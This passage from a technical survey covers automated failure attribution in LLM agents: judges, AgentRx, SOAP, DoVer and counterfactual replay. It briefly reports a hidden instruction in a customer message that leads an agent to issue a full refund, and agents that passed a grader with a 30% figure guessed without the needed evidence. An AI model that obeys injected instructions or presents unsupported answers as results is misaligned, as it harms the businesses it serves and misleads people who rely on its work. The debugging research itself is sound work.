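In the invented run, t* is 2. Barke and colleagues look for the critical failure step, the first error from which the agent does not recover. This is also step 2 here, but the critical failure step depends on what the agent did afterwards, while the decisive error depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at that step.

The two definitions can lead people to blame different steps. In one run by the web-browsing agent team Magentic-One, Zhang and colleagues' annotators blamed step 3, where the web agent could not open the documents it needed. Barke and colleagues argue that this is a misdiagnosis because the team recovered from step 3. They blame step 33. By then the team had switched to its file agent, which had downloaded a document but tried to open it at an invented location.

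But both labels may be right. If the web agent had opened the documents at step 3, the team might never have needed the file agent, so step 3 could still be the decisive error. Both errors seem worth fixing. A developer who blames step 3 would improve access to documents, and one who blames step 33 would improve how the agents keep track of files.

### Who&When and the first judges

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and average about 9 steps, while the other 58 come from a hand-built team and average about 52.

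They tried three ways of asking a language model, the judge, to find the step:

- All-at-Once gives the judge the whole trace and asks for the agent and step in a single call.
- Step-by-Step shows the judge the run one step at a time and stops when the judge reports the decisive error.
- Binary Search asks which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats the question on that half until one step remains.

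For a run of 52 steps, the three methods take one call, up to 52 calls and about six calls, respectively. None worked well: the best step accuracy was 14.2%, and only 8.8% on the long runs.

Much of the judge's error came from miscounting steps. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from AgentBoard's), a study mainly about repairing failed runs by editing and replaying them, repeated the All-at-Once test with GPT-4o. The judge found the labelled step in 15.3% of short runs, compared with 19.1% for random guessing. With the original prompt, it gave a step number higher than the number of steps in the run in about a fifth of short runs. Numbering the steps in the trace raised accuracy to 40.5% on short runs, and from 6.0% to 20.7% on long ones.

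### Results from late 2026

Newer models also do better with plain prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models found the labelled step in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones. The percentages for long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so the best and worst models differed by four runs on that set.

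Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models contain more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. With the best prompt, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in 14% of short runs. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, identified it in 48%. But the probe is trained on labelled runs, so some of its success may come from learning where in a run the labels tend to fall.

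Other work tries to give the judge less to read. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and traces backwards through handoffs between agents and recurring numbers, names or phrases. The judge gets these linked steps in detail and an overview of the rest of the run, then picks one of the linked steps in a single call.

Luo and colleagues also tested this on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. Their method found the exact step in 22–24% of runs, depending on the judge, and used about 22,000 tokens per run. The most accurate alternative found it in 19–22% and used five to ten times as many tokens. With the original All-at-Once prompt, the figure was about 1%. The same judges found the step in 18–19% of runs when given the complete trace with CoLFA's prompt, so most of the gain over All-at-Once came from the prompt's wording.

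### Attribution without step labels

A developer can often tell automatically that a run failed, but labelling the responsible step takes an expert's time. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore designed SOAP, which learns from failed runs whose responsible steps nobody has marked. An open-weight language model reads each step in a collection of these runs and turns it into a list of numbers. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so a standard decomposition of these lists (singular value decomposition) mainly finds directions that describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP uses a selected band of these directions and gives step i the score

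S(i) = 1/(q(i) + ε)

where q(i) is the step's average squared projection onto the band and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A step that fits the ordinary pattern poorly has a small q and a high score.

This score alone would often favour the conspicuous steps late in the run. SOAP therefore uses the model's attention, which indicates how strongly it draws on each earlier step when it reads a later one, to pass suspicion backwards:

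S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

Here B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much they draw on step i, and γ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose that in the invented run, step 2 scores 4 and step 6 scores 5, so step 6 looks worse. Steps 4 and 6 draw equally on step 2, and step 4 scores 1, so B(2) is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. Only step 7 draws on step 6, and it scores 1, so B(6) is 1. With γ = 0.6, the total is 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 for step 2 and 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.6 for step 6, so SOAP correctly picks step 2.

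The table compares step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Ma and colleagues) | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, original prompt (Ma and colleagues) | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o, numbered steps (Ma and colleagues) | 40.5% | 20.7% |
| Five recent models, plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | 52.4% | 32.8% |
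| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The test runs differ somewhat between studies, so gaps of a few points mean little. But SOAP's result is impressive for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the method can analyse traces from agents built on closed models.

SOAP still needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs, about 25 short and 12 long ones, to choose settings such as the band of directions. Before the attention correction, the selected band scored 39.2% on short runs, compared with 12.2% when using all directions. The correction then added about eight points on short runs but only one on long runs, where downstream contamination should be worse.

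### How AgentRx works

AgentRx, the automatic diagnosis system by Barke and colleagues, looks for broken rules before it asks a judge for a verdict:

1. It converts the logs into a common format, which records for each step the agent, the tool and the output.
2. A language model writes constraints. Some come from the tools' specifications and the policy document, if there is one, and apply to the whole run. Others come from the task and the steps so far.
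3. AgentRx checks each step against the constraints. Every constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies at that step, and an assertion, which must then hold. A program checks the assertion if it concerns structured data, and a language model checks it if it concerns meaning.
4. AgentRx records each violation with its step number and the evidence.
5. A judge reads the task, the trace, the violations and a checklist of nine causes. It picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, along with a cause. It can override a violation that the context explains.

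In Mei's shop task, for example, a policy constraint would apply whenever the agent calls the return tool. Its assertion holds if the agent has already described the return and Mei has agreed to it. If the agent skips the confirmation, AgentRx records a violation with the relevant messages as evidence. If the evidence is ambiguous, AgentRx treats the constraint as met, which reduces false alarms.

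The table gives the share of runs in which the judge found the exact critical step, with GPT-5 as the model.

| Setting | Median steps per run | Judge alone | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Other collections | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The score on Flash is high mostly because its runs are short. The gain on τ-bench is about five more of its 39 runs, and the gain on Magentic-One is fewer than two of its 44. Magentic-One has no policy document to supply constraints, and its traces have over three times as many tokens as τ-bench's.

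Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over prior work, but the baseline for that figure is an adapted version of Who&When's judge. The average relative improvement over their own plain judge is about 19%. Even that somewhat overstates the gain, because it uses whichever version of AgentRx did best in each setting. On Flash, that was the version with the checklist but without any violations.

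Violations seem more useful for getting close to the critical step than for identifying it exactly. With violations and the checklist, the judge's average distance from the critical step on Magentic-One fell from 22.5 steps to 12.4, but exact accuracy rose by only three points.

Allowing a tolerance of a few steps always raises the score, but the higher score is less informative when runs are short. On Flash, AgentRx came within three steps of the critical one in 97.6% of runs, and the plain judge did in all of them. No Flash run has more than six steps, so almost any guess would count. Tolerance is more informative on LongRCA, where Luo and colleagues came within five steps in 33–36% of runs, compared with about 7% for a random guess.

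The plain judge cost $0.05 per run, and a cheaper version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once cost $0.18. Writing the constraints accounts for about four-fifths of AgentRx's cost.

Barke and colleagues describe a Flash run in which a database query failed because of a connection problem. Most of the recorded violations concerned whether the agent had used the prescribed queries and the right cluster, so the evidence pointed to a bad tool call instead of a system failure. AgentRx has an optional stage in which a model removes constraints that look wrong, which may help in such cases.

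It would not help with the second kind of mistake, in which the judge picks a real violation that came after the cause. The judge did this when it attributed the failure of the Magentic-One run with the missing PDF to the safety filter.

Finding errors may be easier than deciding which one caused the failure. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess each model call and tool call separately. On long coding traces, 86% of the places it flagged contained an error that human annotators had marked, compared with 7% when it read the whole trace at once. The study comes from Deepchecks and tests the company's own framework. The 86% includes matches with any marked error, and a typical trace contains several, so it does not measure how often the framework would find the one that caused the failure.

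### Is there a single responsible step?

Low accuracy could also mean that the question has no single right answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps in a run can meet the test for a decisive error. In the invented run, the agent could have recovered at step 6 by going back to the table instead of repeating the division. That suggests a different fix, which is to teach the agent to check its inputs when sources disagree. Developers could miss this fix if the label names only the earliest step.

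In other runs, no single correction may be enough. In one shop run that Barke and colleagues annotated, the customer's instructions did not specify which of several black lamps to order. Three steps later, the agent submitted the changes too early, which locked the order before the customer could exchange a backpack. Correcting only one of these problems would probably not have prevented the failure. If so, the run has no decisive error. The missing detail about the lamp is still the critical failure step because it came first.

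Which step counts as decisive also depends on the success rate required, because an agent may act differently each time it continues from a corrected step. If correcting step 2 leads to success 70% of the time and correcting step 6 does so 90% of the time, step 2 is decisive if the required rate is anything above 50%, but step 6 is decisive if it is 80%.

Ma and colleagues looked for such problems in Who&When. They reviewed 29 of the long runs, all on tasks from GAIA, and judged the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

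- In nine runs, the agents made several attempts with different strategies, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.
- In five, two agents shared the blame.
- In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

In one run, for example, the agents first tried scrolling through a website, then used its calendar, then looked for a pattern in the web addresses. The original label places the error at step 32, where the web agent didn't scroll to the bottom as instructed. But the agents abandoned scrolling soon afterwards. While they were using the calendar, the coordinating agent told the web agent to select a year with a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. A fourth attempt ended when a content filter blocked the model.

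GPT-4o agreed with the label in 44% of the clear cases and 24% of the uncertain ones. GPT-5 agreed in 53% and 7%, or about eight of 15 runs and one of 14. One explanation is that a stronger judge disagrees more often with doubtful labels. But runs with several attempts are probably also harder to diagnose. Ma and colleagues had also compared the judges' answers with the labels to find out why the scores were low, which may have made them more likely to doubt labels that the judges had rejected.

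A perfect score on such data is not a realistic target. A judge that matched every clear label but only half of the uncertain ones would score 76%. Annotators in other work don't agree much better. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators experienced with agents labelled failed runs, and their agreement before discussion was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows more than two labellers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps such disagreements in its benchmark as information instead of forcing a single answer.

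Another approach is to create failures whose cause is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. These were made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. This makes the labels much more reliable, although an agent that sometimes fails without a planted error could have failed for another reason. Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested StepFinder, a method trained on runs with planted errors, it found the labelled step in only 16–19% of short Who&When runs, no better than random guessing.

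### Using imperfect answers

A judge that is wrong more often than right can still save a developer time. A method that scores every step, like SOAP, lets the developer check the few most suspect steps first. On LongRCA, a developer who reads the step that CoLFA picks and the five on either side reads about 7% of an average run and has a one-in-three chance of seeing the labelled error. Those 11 steps may well contain some other mistake, which the developer could easily accept as the cause because the judge selected that part of the run.

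Locating the failing step can also reveal patterns across many runs, as long as the judge's errors are roughly random. Suppose 60 of 100 failures began when the agent read its sources, 20 in a calculation and 20 in the final check. Suppose also that two judges each correctly locate the failing step in 50 of the 100 runs.

| Stage | True origin | Judge with evenly spread errors | Judge that blames the final check |
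|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sources | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Calculation | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Final check | 20 | 30 | 70 |

The judge with evenly spread errors makes the stages look more alike, but it still attributes the most failures to reading. The other judge attributes a failure to the final check whenever it misses the true origin, as a judge affected by downstream contamination would. Its counts would lead the developer to work on the final check, even though most of the failures began with reading. More runs would only make the wrong pattern look more certain.

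A hand-labelled sample can reveal this bias and partly correct it. Let p be the true counts of failures at each stage, r the counts the judge reports, and M a table showing what fraction of the failures from each true stage the judge assigns to each stage. Then r = Mp, so p = M⁻¹r. Here the biased judge recognises 25 of every 60 reading failures and never labels other failures as reading failures, so its 25 reports imply 25 ÷ (25/60) = 60 true cases. But if the sample contained only 24 reading failures and the judge recognised 10 of them, the 95% margin of error would range from about 41 true cases to all 100.

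A judge's bias can distort a comparison between two versions of an agent even when the same judge labels both. A judge that tends to blame late steps will have more of them to choose from if the new version checks its work more often. It might then attribute more failures to the final check even if the new checks prevented some failures, so the developer should hand-label a sample of runs from each version.

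## Testing a suspected cause by editing and replaying the run

A diagnosis based on reading a trace is a hypothesis, even when an expert makes it. Developers can test it with counterfactual replay: restoring the run to an earlier step, changing something there and letting the agent continue. In the invented run about revenue per store, the suspected mistake is at step 2, where the agent read 412 stores instead of 438. The developer restores the run to that step, changes the number to 438 and lets the agent continue. If it now answers €2.0 million, the result supports the hypothesis. If it still fails, either the misreading didn't cause the failure or there was another cause as well.

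The definition of a decisive error describes this same edit-and-replay experiment, but judges who only read the trace have to guess its result. Running the experiment also reduces the need for human labels of the faulty step, which are often uncertain.

### How DoVer works

DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, automates the test for teams of agents. It has four stages:

1. A language model splits the trace into attempts, each of which starts when the agents make a new plan.
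2. For each attempt, a model names the agent and step it suspects and gives a reason.
3. A model turns that suspicion into an edit. It either rewrites the coordinating agent's instruction to another agent or changes the overall plan.
4. DoVer restores the saved state from just before the suspected step, makes the edit and runs the agents forward, three times per edit.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three replays succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the edit in at least two replays, the verdict depends on how many more of the task's milestones they reached. Progress of more than 20% makes the hypothesis partly validated, and anything less makes it refuted. All other cases are inconclusive.

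| Tasks | Edited attempts | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (maths problems) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

DoVer turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes on the web and file tasks, and 49% on the maths problems, which used a different agent system. It confirmed or refuted about 30–60% of the hypotheses.

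For a question about a train timetable, the model hypothesized that the run had failed because the web agent hadn't opened a data file, although the agent had opened it. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, and it did, but the run failed again, which refuted the hypothesis.

In one inconclusive case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved how the agent handled PDFs. DoVer's edits could then rescue three runs that had been inconclusive. An inconclusive result can lead to a fix if someone finds out why the agents didn't carry out the edit.

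DoVer may label a correct hypothesis "refuted". If a run contains two independent mistakes, correcting one of them still leaves the run failing. The edit may also be poor. When the small model Qwen3-8B diagnosed the failures and wrote the edits, 11.3% of replays on the mixed GAIA tasks succeeded. With three examples of good edits in its prompt, 14.3% succeeded, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

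### What an unedited replay would have achieved

An agent replayed from an earlier step chooses its later actions again, so it may succeed even without an edit. Suppose a developer replays each of 100 failed runs twice from the suspected step, once unedited and once with an edit. The unedited replays succeed 20% of the time and the edited ones 35%. The edit therefore raised the success rate by 15 percentage points, since about 20 of the 35 successes would probably have happened without it.

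Even this result has a margin of error of about 12 points. The developer would need roughly 140 replays of each kind to detect the same difference reliably in one particular run. Three replays can therefore show that an edit nearly always works, but they can't distinguish a modest improvement from luck.

DoVer doesn't compare edited replays with unedited ones. Ma and colleagues did compare it with two other methods. In one, a model criticises and revises the final answer. In the other, the agents get such criticism and an extra round of work. Neither method rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs, but neither went back to an earlier step, so we can't tell from this result how often unedited replays would have succeeded. If they would succeed 20% of the time, DoVer's two-out-of-three rule would validate about 10% of useless edits.

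Luck may well have played a large part in the maths result. *MASIF* (2026) compared replays that kept the original step with replays that corrected it, in seven combinations of agent system and tasks. Correcting the step clearly helped in four. But with the type of agent system and maths problems that DoVer used, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed without edits, and corrections added no clear benefit. The two studies used different runs, so subtracting 42.1 from 49 wouldn't give DoVer's true effect, but the effect could be small.

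*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark that simulates the back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The benchmark discards or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't use it to give the agent advice.

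Thirteen models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points on 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again, and no two models differed by a statistically significant amount. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have ranked fourth by its raw success rate of 53.2%, but ranked ninth after Canale and Soulis subtracted the successes that occurred without an edit.

Small differences in an edit can change whether the replay succeeds. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the final check found that the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and at least four of five replays of each edit succeeded, compared with one of five unedited replays. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount at step 42. All five of its replays failed, although three of five unedited replays from that step succeeded.

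The success rate of unedited replays also depends on where they start. For the same 62 failures, unedited replays succeeded 3.5% of the time from the first irreversible action, such as a refund, but 27.7% of the time from a randomly chosen step. Part of this gap arises because Canale and Soulis selected failures with a low success rate when replayed from the first irreversible action. Still, a baseline measured at one step can't be used for another.

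Luck seems to play a smaller role on hard web tasks. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs from three agent systems. Up to three complete reruns rescued 6.90% of them, while a single edit based on visible symptoms, such as repeated actions, rescued 20.15%. One edit at a random step rescued only 3.73%, so making an edit wasn't enough by itself. But the guided and random edits differed in both the step chosen and the repair instructions, so the study doesn't show which of the two made the difference.

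Successful runs were also unstable. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once, even with the model at its least random setting. A failed run that later passes has therefore not necessarily been repaired.

### CausalFlow's generous rule

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) also tests replacements without an unedited replay for comparison. For each step, a model proposes up to three corrections, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. If several work, *CausalFlow* keeps the one that changes the fewest words, because small repairs are easier to interpret and could serve as training examples.

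Taking the best of three continuations can easily make a useless correction look effective. If continuations after such a correction succeed 20% of the time, at least one of three will succeed in 49% of cases. A long run gives the method many chances to flag a step that didn't cause the failure.

Bonagiri and colleagues report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but many of these are predictions. On the two benchmarks that involve web searches, a language model judged whether the corrected run would have succeeded, without running it. People checked 30 repairs on each of these benchmarks and confirmed 90.9% on one and 86.2% on the other. The model that wrote the corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate on SealQA Hard by 21 points, from 21.9%.

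The method's record-keeping can cause failures too. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, agents that had to log their work as structured steps solved 75.0% of problems, while a model that answered directly solved 88.1%. CausalFlow's repairs raised the agents' score to the same 88.1%. On programming problems, asking the model to revise its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, while CausalFlow repaired 41.2%. Simple revision might therefore suit a developer who only wants more correct answers, but CausalFlow's smaller edits would be more useful for finding out what went wrong.

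### Letting the agent decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses unedited replays as the measurement itself and models the run as a causal graph. At step k, the agent sees a state sₖ, which contains its instructions, its tools and all messages so far. It samples an action aₖ with probability π(aₖ | sₖ), and the environment returns a result oₖ. The action and result become part of the next state, so each step can influence every later one and, through them, the outcome.

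To measure a step's effect, Causal Agent Replay keeps everything before it, has the same agent choose a new action there and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times. For a failed run, the effect of step k is

Δₖ = 1 − P(failure | the agent decides again at step k)

The method can also force a particular action, alter a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model from that step on. Resampling is the simplest option because nobody has to propose a correction. But testing a mistake that the agent always makes requires an edit, because resampling would only repeat the mistake.

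Comparing effect sizes doesn't locate the cause, because having the agent decide again at an early step also changes every later decision. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund, and the agent obeys it. Suppose the agent would obey 40% of the time if it decided again.

| Step at which the agent decides again | Runs that still fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
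| Look up the order | 40% | 60 points |
| Decide to refund | 40% | 60 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems as important as deciding to refund, but only because the agent makes the refund decision again when the run is replayed from the lookup. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Making a new decision after that step no longer rescues the run. With too few replays, the interval may include zero even at the right step, and the method would then select an earlier one.

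This rule and the definition of a decisive error can pick out different steps. In the run about revenue per store, the agent could still have recovered at step 6, so the rule might select that step or a later one instead of the misreading at step 2. The selected step is the agent's last realistic chance to recover, which may be a good place for an automatic check.

### Failures that need two mistakes

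Testing one step at a time gives misleading results when a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Shah divides responsibility between them with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in set S keep their original actions and the agent decides again at all the others. The Shapley value of step i is the average of

v(S with i added) − v(S)

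over all the orders in which one could add the steps.

Shah tested this on an invented three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The process then fails 9% of the time if neither step keeps its original action, 30% if one does and 100% if both do. Keeping the first original action therefore raises the probability of failure by 0.21, and keeping the second raises it by another 0.70. Each step's exact value is the average of these two increases, 0.455. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third.

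The single-step method would give the earlier of the two steps an effect of 91 points and the later step an effect of 70, because resampling the earlier step also resamples the later one. These effects add up to 161 points, although the two steps together raise the probability of failure by only 91. Shapley values avoid this double counting but need many more replays. Ten steps have 1,024 possible sets, so the Shapley method estimates the average from a random sample of orders.

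Shah validated the method only on synthetic processes with planted causes. This is a sensible check that the calculations work, but it doesn't show that the method finds the causes of real agents' failures. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects. For example, a developer investigating a wrong refund couldn't reasonably issue hundreds of real refunds to find the cause.

### What a successful edit shows

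If an edited replay succeeds clearly more often than an unedited one, the edit is enough to rescue that run at least some of the time, but the edited step may not have been the only cause. In the compensation run, instead of editing the email, two models had the agent look up an order at step 34. Three of five replays then succeeded, compared with none of the unedited ones. Canale and Soulis also describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could rescue the run, so their score measures effective repairs rather than root causes.

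Experiments on ordinary conversations suggest that a failed conversation often has several places where an edit would improve the result. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced one of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest of the user's messages. At least one such replacement improved the result in 151 of 237 conversations that had gone badly, and more than one did in 100 of those 151. Some of the improvements were probably luck, because the edited replays were compared with the original result rather than with unedited replays. In a smaller test that used unedited replays, 57 of 219 replacements helped, 127 made no difference and 35 did harm.

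An edit can also produce a pass without fixing the problem. In one task, agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. On a rerun, they gave 30% as their answer, based on general weather patterns, and the grader accepted it. Luan and colleagues point out that the agents still lacked the evidence whose absence had caused the original failure.

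A successful edit also does not show that a fix will generalise, because the developer cannot type the right number of stores into every future run. The developer has to turn the edit into a general change to the system, such as an instruction to check the year above each column, and test the changed system on other tasks.

Those tasks should include ones the agent already passes. Li and colleagues also tried replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" on tasks with pass-or-fail results. This turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Chance contributed to both figures. A developer who replayed only the failures would have seen a 51% repair rate, but the success rate across all the conversations rose by less than 6 percentage points.

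### Restoring the run faithfully

These experiments assume that the restored run matches the original at the point of the edit. To restore the run, DoVer loads a saved copy of the state, while ReplayRCA repeats every recorded action from the start and checks that each result is identical. Luan and colleagues restart the agents and feed them recorded responses from models and tools until they reach the chosen step. Any of these methods can miss details that nobody recorded.

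In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested restoring runs from saved copies in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed program so that the model couldn't cause differences. Although the saved copies were identical, the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

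The copies omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determines which tool calls fail. Including it made all 24 runs match the originals. Comparing restored runs with one another wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they all started from the same wrong position and always agreed. Comparing final verdicts wouldn't have revealed it either, because the verdicts never changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, reported how often restored runs matched the originals.

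Liu and Lu did a larger check in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (November 2026). They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, first with the declared settings and then with the random number generator reset before each interaction. The table shows how many reruns matched the original runs on each basis of comparison.

| Comparison | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
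|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap shrinks from 26 runs to four when the printed output doesn't have to match. Most of the rejected replays differed only in text about when a login would expire. In four others, the text matched but the databases differed, for example in their password-reset codes. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

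The right comparison depends on what the developer wants to do next. Different text doesn't matter to recorded code, but a live agent reads it and may act differently. Even a replay that passes all three checks can behave differently afterwards if it hasn't restored the following:

- **The position in the random number sequence.** In one AppWorld run, two replays had identical databases, but the same request for a password reset then stored different codes.
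- **Login tokens and the list of cancelled ones.** AppWorld keeps the list outside its database. In another test on that run, a program logged out and then tried to change a playlist using an earlier token. One replay had reused that token for its latest login, so logging out cancelled it and the change failed. The other had a newer token, so the change went through.
- **Responses from outside services.** Luan and colleagues saw Wikipedia answer a request in the original run but reject it during the replay because of too many requests.
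- **Timing.** *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, notes that replayed actions can fall out of step with the saved run. It retries such replays up to three times.

Rewriting an agent's message history doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as issuing a wrong refund. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend that developers who want to measure a mistake's full effect either restore the run to a point before the mistake or change the history and the environment together.

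A developer can compare edited and unedited replays fairly by starting both from the same restored state, even if that state is slightly wrong. To apply the result to the original failure, the developer also has to check that unedited replays match the original run. Even with perfect restoration, the model's randomness can make replays differ. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits two more times at the least random setting, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

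## Removing, swapping and perfecting parts of the agent system

Editing and replaying a failed run tests one suspected cause in that run. To decide what to change in the agent as a whole, a developer has to modify the system and run it on a full set of tasks. An ablation removes or disables one part, such as the memory. A swap replaces the model or the harness with another. Oracle substitution replaces a part with a perfect version, usually by giving the agent the output that a perfect part would have produced, and the resulting gain in score is that part's headroom.

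| Experiment | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Switch off the document search | Is the search worth its cost and upkeep? |
| Swap | Run the same model in another harness | Would a different harness do better? |
| Oracle substitution | Hand the agent the documents it needs | How much could better search gain? |

Ablation and oracle substitution can give opposite impressions of the same part. Suppose a shop agent passes 60% of tasks with its document search, 58% without it and 80% when it is given the right documents. A developer who ran only the ablation might delete the search because it seems to add almost nothing, but the oracle result shows that a better search could add up to 20 points. If the agent instead passed 30% without the search and 62% with the right documents, the search would be essential, but improving it would add little.

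### Headroom in object detection

Image-recognition researchers measured headroom long before language-model agents existed. In *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (2012), Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai studied programs that draw boxes around objects in photographs. They sorted false alarms into badly placed boxes, confusion with a similar object (a cat taken for a dog), confusion with a dissimilar object, and background mistaken for an object. They then recalculated the detector's score as if it had never made one of these kinds of mistake.

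The gains didn't match the error counts. Background errors made up nearly a quarter of the most confident false alarms for vehicles, but removing all of them would have raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1, by only about 0.04. Placing boxes more accurately and separating similar objects better could have raised it much more.

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, turned this idea into a general tool with six error types and an oracle for each. The headroom for oracle o is

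ΔAPₒ = APₒ − AP

where AP is the original average precision and APₒ is the average precision after the oracle has fixed one type of error. They measure every gain from the original detector. An earlier toolkit had fixed one type after another and kept the previous fixes in place, which makes the later fixes look more valuable.

A simplified example shows why. A detector reports 20 objects, of which 10 are real, 5 are background and 5 are confusions with other objects, so 50% of its reports are correct. Removing the background errors raises this to 67% (10 out of 15), and then removing the confusions raises it to 100%. The second fix seems to add 33 points and the first only 17, although either one alone would add 17. When Bolya and colleagues reversed the order in which they removed two error types from a real detector's results, background errors appeared far less important.

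They also point out that developers never eliminate one kind of error completely before starting on the next, so the gain measured for a late fix in a long sequence assumes a situation that won't occur. The same is true of agents, which are also harder to test this way. A program can correct a detector's saved output and recompute the score, but an agent acts on what each part gives it, so it has to run again after each correction.

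### Giving an agent a perfect part

*τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, includes 114 technical-support tasks for a phone company. A language model again plays the customer, but this customer has tools too. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's system, for example, while only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone. Barres and colleagues ran every task four times in each of three modes:

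- **Normal.** The agent and the customer each control their own tools.
- **No user.** The agent gets a ticket that describes the problem, and it controls all the tools itself.
- **Oracle plan.** The agent gets the correct sequence of tool calls, but it still has to talk the customer through the customer's share.

In normal mode, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 34% of tasks and o4-mini completed 42%. Without a user, they completed about 52% and 67%, gains of 18 and 25 points. The plan also raised both scores, especially o4-mini's. A developer could conclude that coordinating with the customer is a major weakness of both models, but that much of the difficulty has other causes. As tasks required more actions, the gap between normal and no-user mode shrank from 30–40 points to less than 20.

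Coordination probably accounts for only part of the 18 and 25 points, though. The ticket states the criteria for success, so the agent without a user also has a clearer task. Removing the customer also removes the customer's mistakes, and Barres and colleagues found mistakes that made the task impossible in 3 of 50 conversations. Evaluators could check for the first problem by adding the success criteria to the normal agent's prompt and measuring how much of the gap remains.

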